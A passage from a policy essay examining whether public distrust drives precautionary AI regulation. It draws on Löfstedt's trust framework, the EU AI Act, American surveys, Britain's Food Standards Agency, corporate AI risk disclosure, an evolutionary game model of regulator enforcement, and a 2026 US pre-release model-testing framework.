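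Both results fit earlier environmental research that Bullock and colleagues review. People who trust their government are more willing to accept green taxes and regulation, and people who distrust the fuel industry are more likely to want limits on fossil fuels. Löfstedt's argument does not clearly separate distrust of government from distrust of industry. In his main examples, such as mad cow disease, the public lost confidence in the industry and officials at the same time.

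### From demand to law

Public demand for control of AI predates ChatGPT and has never been limited to Europe. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) and found that 82% thought AI and robots needed careful management, a share comparable to that in European surveys. Since demand was similar, something else must explain why the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 while Congress has passed nothing like it.

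The AI Act bans some uses of AI, including harmful manipulation and social scoring by governments. It classes other systems as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets hired or admitted to a school. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must set up a system for managing its risks, guard against bias in its data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These requirements are close to the kind of precaution Löfstedt accepted, in which regulators still assess the danger and adjust the rules to it. The European Parliament had gone further in a 2017 resolution on robotics, which proposed a code of conduct telling researchers to follow the precautionary principle.

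In *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union*, Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024) argue that distrust probably helped put AI on the political agenda. They mean distrust of the technology, not of regulators, so their argument, even if correct, supports only part of Löfstedt's explanation.

Guitton and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from official documents. After Google DeepMind's program beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, governments began to treat AI as a strategic matter. In October 2017, EU leaders asked the European Commission to act. In its 2018 AI strategy, the Commission stressed the need to build trust. An expert group's April 2019 report used the word "trust" 145 times in 41 pages. Guitton and colleagues infer that if officials thought they had to build trust, distrust was likely present.

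That inference is weak. Officials may talk about building trust because they want people to buy a new product, and in the same documents they often worry that Europe would fall behind the United States and China. Guitton and colleagues also treat regulators' wish to regulate as a sign of distrust, so that wish cannot also show that distrust came first.

To test for causation, Guitton and colleagues compare AI with supermarket self-checkouts, which also automate human work and spread in the same period. They find no clear distrust of self-checkouts and no call for EU rules on them. But self-checkouts are far less dangerous than AI could be, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of distrust from the effect of danger. They claim only that distrust, combined with other causes such as fear for jobs, makes political attention more likely.

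Their history of aviation shows that distrust can also lead to rules when the regulator is not protecting itself from a scandal. In the 1920s many Americans were afraid to fly, and investors were reluctant to put money into airlines. The industry itself lobbied for federal regulation because it hoped safety rules would bring in passengers and capital, and it got that regulation in 1926.

The later history of the AI Act gives little support to the idea that the level of trust determines the level of precaution. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted the Parliament to add duties for the large general-purpose models behind such products. In November 2025, before the main high-risk duties had taken effect, the Commission proposed postponing them. The date would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and from August 2027 to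 as late as August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Commission cited unfinished technical standards and the burden on business, not a recovery in public trust.

International polling also fits the thesis poorly. In Pew's 2025 survey, Germans and the Dutch trusted their own countries to regulate AI far more than Americans trusted theirs, yet Germany and the Netherlands had the stricter law. Greeks, who had the least trust, live under the same AI Act as Germans. The poll came after the Act, so the Act might have made Germans more trusting, but that would not explain why Greeks had so little trust under the same law.

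The United States is the clearest case of distrust without precautionary law. Bullock and colleagues describe federal policy as mostly about speeding up AI development, and contrast it with the public's wish for restraint. Some states, including California, have passed their own AI laws, and the federal government has arranged to test some new models before release. But three years after Americans said in the survey that they favoured slowing AI down, Congress had not acted on that preference.

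Aghion and colleagues found a similar exception in the former socialist countries, where distrust was high but regulation was light. They concluded that these countries were not yet in equilibrium. One could argue the same of the United States and predict that strict AI laws will follow, but unless the prediction includes a date, continued inaction by Congress could not refute it.

Comparisons of American and European regulation also cast doubt on the idea that distrust leads to precaution. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Jonathan Wiener and three colleagues, compared the two from about 1970 through case studies and a sample of 100 risks. It found that Europe was not more precautionary overall, though it became slightly more so relative to the United States over the period. Europe was more cautious about GM crops and hormones in beef, while the United States was more cautious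 about fine particles in the air and mad cow disease in donated blood. If a general loss of trust had made European regulators precautionary, they should have become stricter about most risks, but the pattern looks more like a series of separate decisions about each hazard.

### Precaution because of the hazard

People may also want precaution about AI because they think it could do serious harm and nobody knows how likely that is. If so, their opinion of the regulator would hardly matter. Viklund reports that Sjöberg suggested a similar reason why trust had a weak effect in his own data, which is that people can think experts are honest and competent but still believe scientific knowledge has clear limits.

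A regulator with excellent staff and no ties to industry might still be unable to predict what a new AI model will do. Someone who trusted that regulator completely could reasonably want it to delay the model's release, because a government can end a delay when it learns more but may not be able to reverse harm the model causes. If the harm would be a thousand times as bad as the delay, a delay that prevented it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeded one in a thousand. Trust does not affect this calculation, except perhaps in deciding whose estimate of the chance to believe.

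The American survey gives this explanation considerable support. After Bullock and colleagues controlled for all three kinds of trust, perceived risk was the best predictor of wanting AI slowed down (0.49) and of wanting bans (0.59). Adding perceived risk raised the share of variation explained from 28% to 46% for a slowdown and from 20% to 46% for bans. On average, respondents slightly disagreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction but agreed that it might harm future generations, so they were not simply reacting to talk of extinction.

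Perceived risk may depend partly on trust, because few people can judge a model's dangers for themselves and the rest have to rely on somebody else. These figures therefore do not show that people are responding to the real hazard. The questions also overlap, since a person who thinks AI may harm future generations is already close to saying that it should slow down.

GM food is the best example for Löfstedt's side. According to Guitton and colleagues, European campaigners turned against it before there was any known case of harm to health, and much of their anger was about the conduct of one American company, Monsanto. American farmers adopted the same crops, so the difference in response can't be due to a difference in hazard. Distrust of a developer could probably explain it.

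Worry about the hazard and distrust of developers both seem to increase support for precautionary AI rules, while distrust of regulators seems to matter least. Regulators who hope that earning trust will reduce the pressure for precaution may therefore be disappointed. People who worry about the hazard would still want strict rules, and those who came to think the government could enforce them might want them more.

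## Whether to rebuild trust or impose binding rules first

In the United States, binding rules for AI seem like a better first step than trying to rebuild trust. Americans seem mainly to doubt the motives of AI developers and of their government, and neither can remove that doubt by promising to behave well. But the evidence for any remedy is thin, and the best of it concerns food rather than AI. Rules may also reassure nobody if people distrust the body that enforces them. Löfstedt would begin by finding out why people are distrustful. Some scholars would begin with enforcement, and others doubt that regulators should be trying to win trust at all.

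### Matching the remedy to the distrust

The case for Löfstedt's approach is that no single remedy works on every kind of distrust. A citizens' panel, for example, won't reassure people who think an AI regulator's staff don't understand AI. A regulator that doesn't first diagnose the distrust can spend years on the wrong remedy, which Löfstedt's decision tree should prevent. Diagnosis can also save effort, because where people already trust the experts, as at Barsebäck, a regulator may need neither deliberation nor a new law.

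One weakness of Löfstedt's method is that it works just as well for a body that deserves no trust. An AI developer could learn from a survey that people doubt its motives and respond by hiring a more likeable spokesman. Löfstedt would presumably object, since false reassurance about mad cow disease is one of his main examples of how officials lose trust. But his decision tree starts from how much people trust a body and why, and a risk manager could follow it without asking whether their trust or distrust is justified.

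### Rules before trust

In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), Bran Knowles of Lancaster University and John Richards of IBM argue that people distrust AI because nobody reliably enforces rules for it. They start from the public's position. A company that buys an AI system can test it first, but someone whose loan application the system rejects may not know that AI was involved, could not inspect the system anyway, and cannot opt out. Public distrust therefore puts little commercial pressure on developers to improve.

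Knowles and Richards argue that people judge AI as a whole, much as they judge banking or medicine, because nobody can check every AI system they encounter. People ask whether rules exist, whether anyone punishes those who break them, and whether the people in charge have enough power. Knowles and Richards want developers to document how they built and tested their systems, and expert auditors to check the documents against the law. Decisions about particular systems would build up into something like case law, and regulators would announce when they had found a harmful system and stopped its use.

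They think voluntary commitments can't replace this, because such commitments leave the public dependent on each company's goodwill. They also think explaining to the public how AI works could reduce trust, by suggesting that people must judge its safety for themselves.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Trust* (2023), observes that people eat in restaurants without knowing the cook because they rely on health codes. He expects companies to behave only as well as the law and their reputations require. He would put legal duties on the companies that control AI, including a duty to act in users' interests, like the duty doctors and lawyers owe their patients and clients.

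Neither argument rests on a test of whether enforcement raises trust. Greeks have little trust in their country's regulation of AI despite the EU's AI Act, which might seem to count against both arguments. Knowles and Richards could fairly answer that Greeks had not yet seen the law enforced, since its main duties for high-risk AI had not taken effect. But for the same reason, there cannot yet be much evidence from Europe for their view.

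Judging by his cases, which concern other technologies, Löfstedt would probably reply that enforcement reassures people only if they trust the enforcer. Shell had official backing to sink the Brent Spar, but the public sided with Greenpeace. He could add that International Paper raised trust in Maine by involving its critics, without waiting for new rules. However, the Maine case also supports imposing binding rules first, because the company was already required to get new licences for its dams, which gave it a strong reason to negotiate.

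### Whether trust should be the goal

A regulator that aims for trust may get it without deserving it. In *The problem with trust*, Krüger and Wilson (2022) reviewed more than 100 publications on AI and society, including 29 government strategies and white papers, and found that writers often treated public trust as a raw material. The Nordic Council of Ministers called trust "a type of gold" for its region, and Belgium's AI strategy said innovation was "off the table" without it. AI systems need data, and people supply more of it to services they trust, so governments and companies have a reason to seek trust even if their systems don't merit it. Krüger and Wilson call this the commodification of trust. They chose the publications selectively, so their review shows that this attitude exists in official documents but not how common it is.

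The European Commission reasoned similarly when planning the AI Act. Its 2020 white paper described lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". The Commission expected regulation to raise trust, which would in turn raise consumption and innovation, as The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) explains. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt object that the Act equates trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable.

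People may distrust an AI system even when its risk is acceptable. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system misses one tumour in fifty, and doctors working alone miss two in fifty. A regulator could reasonably accept that risk. A patient might still doubt that the hospital would admit a mistake, or that the system works equally well for people like her. Laux and colleagues warn that citizens may end up trusting AI more or less than it deserves.

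*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* gives a more favourable account, in which the Act's risk categories and certificates stand in for a judgement that most people can't make themselves. A buyer who sees the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules, relies on a process that officials oversee. The mark is therefore only as reliable as that oversight, and Knowles and Richards make a similar argument.

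Maggetti (2026) argues in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* that AI systems have a form of agency and can take part in relationships of trust with people. Maggetti does not reject trust as a goal. Schneier would resist the idea that AI systems can take part in such relationships, since he thinks they are services and that companies profit when users mistake them for friends.

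Löfstedt's best reply to those who would aim only for trustworthiness is probably the example of the MMR vaccine, though this is again a reconstruction of his argument. The vaccine deserved trust, but many parents lost confidence in it and uptake fell. A regulator that ignored public opinion because its own work was sound would have missed a danger to children. That seems right, but it is a reason to care about trust as well as trustworthiness, not to pursue trust first.

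### Evidence from the Food Standards Agency

Britain set up the Food Standards Agency in April 2000, after mad cow disease had badly damaged confidence in official food advice. The agency works at arm's length from ministers, can publish advice without their agreement, and holds its board meetings in public. According to the National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003), the share of people confident in the agency's role in protecting health rose from 50% in 2000 to 60% in 2002.

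The new agency may deserve only part of the credit. FoodNavigator's *Brits worry about other things than food safety* (2003) reported that concern about mad cow disease fell from 61% to 45% over the same period, so almost any food regulator might have gained public confidence. The share of people who had heard of the agency also rose from 58% to 76%. The share who were "not very confident" fell only from 11% to 10%, so the agency seems to have won over people without a firm opinion more than people who distrusted it.

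The agency's formal independence did not convince most of the public that its information was unbiased. In 2002 only a third thought the information was independent and unbiased, while 28% thought it reflected the government's views and 23% the food industry's. Since 60% were confident in the agency, many people must have trusted it without believing it was fully independent.

Later figures show that people can trust a specialist regulator much more than they trust the government. Etienne, McEntaggart and Rigoni (2018), in *Trust in a changing world*, a review for the agency, reported that 69% of people who had heard of the agency trusted it to do its job. Surveys at the time put trust in government at roughly 35% to 45%. They advised the agency to keep its independence and not to treat transparency as a "silver bullet", which fits Löfstedt's doubts about openness. They also recommended ways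 to become trustworthy rather than to win trust, because people often trust bodies that don't deserve it.

A specialist regulator may still lose public trust when the government does. The Food Standards Agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* reports that trust in the agency to ensure that food is safe and accurately described fell from 78% to 69% between late 2022 and mid-2023, as trust in government was also falling. Most of the change came from people who now neither trusted nor distrusted the agency. These percentages come from a survey that began in 2020, and the agency says its results are not comparable with the earlier ones.

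The same review describes research on food in six countries. People trusted the food system where high trust in the state made up for distrust of the industry, and did not where trust in the state was too low to compensate. American attitudes to AI look more like those in the second group, which is an argument for giving the job of regulating AI to a body with some independence from both the government and the companies.

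Americans seem to want such a body, though not overwhelmingly. In October 2026 Navigator Research asked them to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the options. Even with three choices, more than half of respondents left out the independent experts. The new agency was also hypothetical, and a real one would have a budget and a director and would eventually make mistakes.

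### What companies disclose

Companies could try to earn trust without new laws by being open about the risks of AI, but most large companies have not done so. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900 for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. They found that 32% of the top 100 acknowledged none, and they estimate that the figure for the top 1,000 is 62%.

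The companies that did mention risks tended to mention familiar ones. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Companies that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely to mention it. Of the top 100 companies, 71 described some kind of safeguard, but they rarely said which risk it was for.

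An outsider can't distinguish a company that manages its risks without reporting it from one that doesn't manage them. Saeri and colleagues conclude that current disclosure is not sufficient to build trust. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure trust. Their sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed.

Supporters of binding rules cite climate reporting as evidence that such rules can change what companies do. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. Changing companies' behavior may matter more than whether the rule makes people trust them.

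### When trust depends on enforcement

Distrust could also be useful if people refused to use AI until regulators did their job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) explores this with a mathematical model in which users, developers and regulators copy their most successful peers. Users choose whether to adopt AI, developers whether to pay for safety, and regulators whether to pay for enforcement. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt AI.

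In the basic version, users cannot tell a careful regulator from a careless one. Enforcement costs money and brings in nothing, so regulators stop doing it. Developers then stop paying for safety, however large the fine, because nobody imposes it. Everybody adopts unsafe AI if it is still of some use, and nobody does if it does more harm than good. When everybody adopts it, the public fully trusts AI that doesn't deserve it, much as Krüger and Wilson fear.

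Rewarding regulators for each unsafe developer they catch helps for a while. But once developers behave well, regulators have nobody to catch, so they stop enforcing and unsafe developers return.

Things change when users can see a regulator's record and adopt AI only if the record is good. A regulator that cuts corners now loses its funding. Its gain from enforcing the rules is

*xF* − *c* + *x*(1 − *y*)(*r* − *p*)

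where *x* is the share of users willing to adopt AI under a good regulator, *F* is the funding, *c* is the cost of enforcement, *y* is the share of developers who comply, *r* is the reward for catching an unsafe developer and *p* is the cost of punishing one. If every user is willing and every developer complies, the gain is simply *F* − *c*. Alalawi and colleagues set the funding at 4. When enforcement costs 0.5, the regulator gains 3.5 by continuing, even with nobody left to catch.

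When enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1, and the arrangement fails. If unsafe AI does more harm than good, trust, enforcement and safety never develop. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for the most advanced AI, because testing it takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power. They recommend that governments build their own capacity to test AI and help the public learn which regulators do reliable work.

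The formula also implies that enforcement fails if no users would adopt AI even under a good regulator, because *x* is then zero and enforcement brings only a cost. With the lower enforcement cost and compliant developers, more than an eighth of users must be willing to adopt AI before the benefit of enforcement exceeds its cost. The model therefore supports scepticism that responds to evidence, but not distrust that nothing could change.

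Real users probably do not behave like those in the model. Knowles and Richards argue that people often cannot refuse AI, which would remove the pressure on regulators. Americans have also widely adopted chatbots despite their low confidence in the government to regulate AI, so many users are evidently not waiting for a better regulator. A public agency's budget comes from the legislature and need not rise when more people use AI. Voters might pressure the agency instead, but only if they could see how well it was doing.

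### A worked case: testing models before release

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that within weeks the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

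The arrangement resembles Löfstedt's consensual model in that officials and companies deal with each other in private, under flexible terms, and the public learns the result. It differs in how much force the government used, and it has no obvious equivalent of the trade unions that once helped to represent everyone else. More importantly, Americans distrust both officials and companies, so they are unlikely to accept such closeness the way the British once did.

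Löfstedt's method would start with a survey of public trust in the testers, since people who distrust Washington may still trust them. If the survey found that people doubted the testers' competence, the government could publish their qualifications and past results. If people doubted their motives, as existing polls suggest, it could move the testing to a body that neither the White House nor the developers control. Confidence might then also swing less when the presidency changes party. Löfstedt would probably want officials to explain test results quickly and clearly, not just release the raw data, because he thought that when officials stayed silent, others defined the risk first. These suggestions extend his advice to a case he did not write about.

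Knowles and Richards would want Congress to make the tests compulsory, with published standards, auditors with legal powers, and visible penalties. Krüger and Wilson would ask whether the tests find dangerous behaviour, and would not count a rise in the polls as success. The model of Alalawi and colleagues adds a practical objection to the secrecy, because people cannot make their trust depend on a regulator's record they are not allowed to see.

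Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed test report could help someone misuse a model or reveal a company's trade secrets. That does not justify hiding who does the testing, what standard a model has to meet, or what happens if it fails. Publishing those terms would take little effort, and every approach discussed here gives some reason to do it. It would not be enough by itself, because only a binding rule can assure people who doubt the developers' motives that a company cannot decline the test or ignore the result.

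The approaches would conflict if a published test showed that a popular model was dangerous and public trust then fell. Löfstedt would probably worry that the alarm would make officials too cautious about other models. Knowles and Richards would expect trust to recover once people saw the government keep the model off the market. Krüger and Wilson could reply that trust did not need to be restored, because people would be right to trust that model less.
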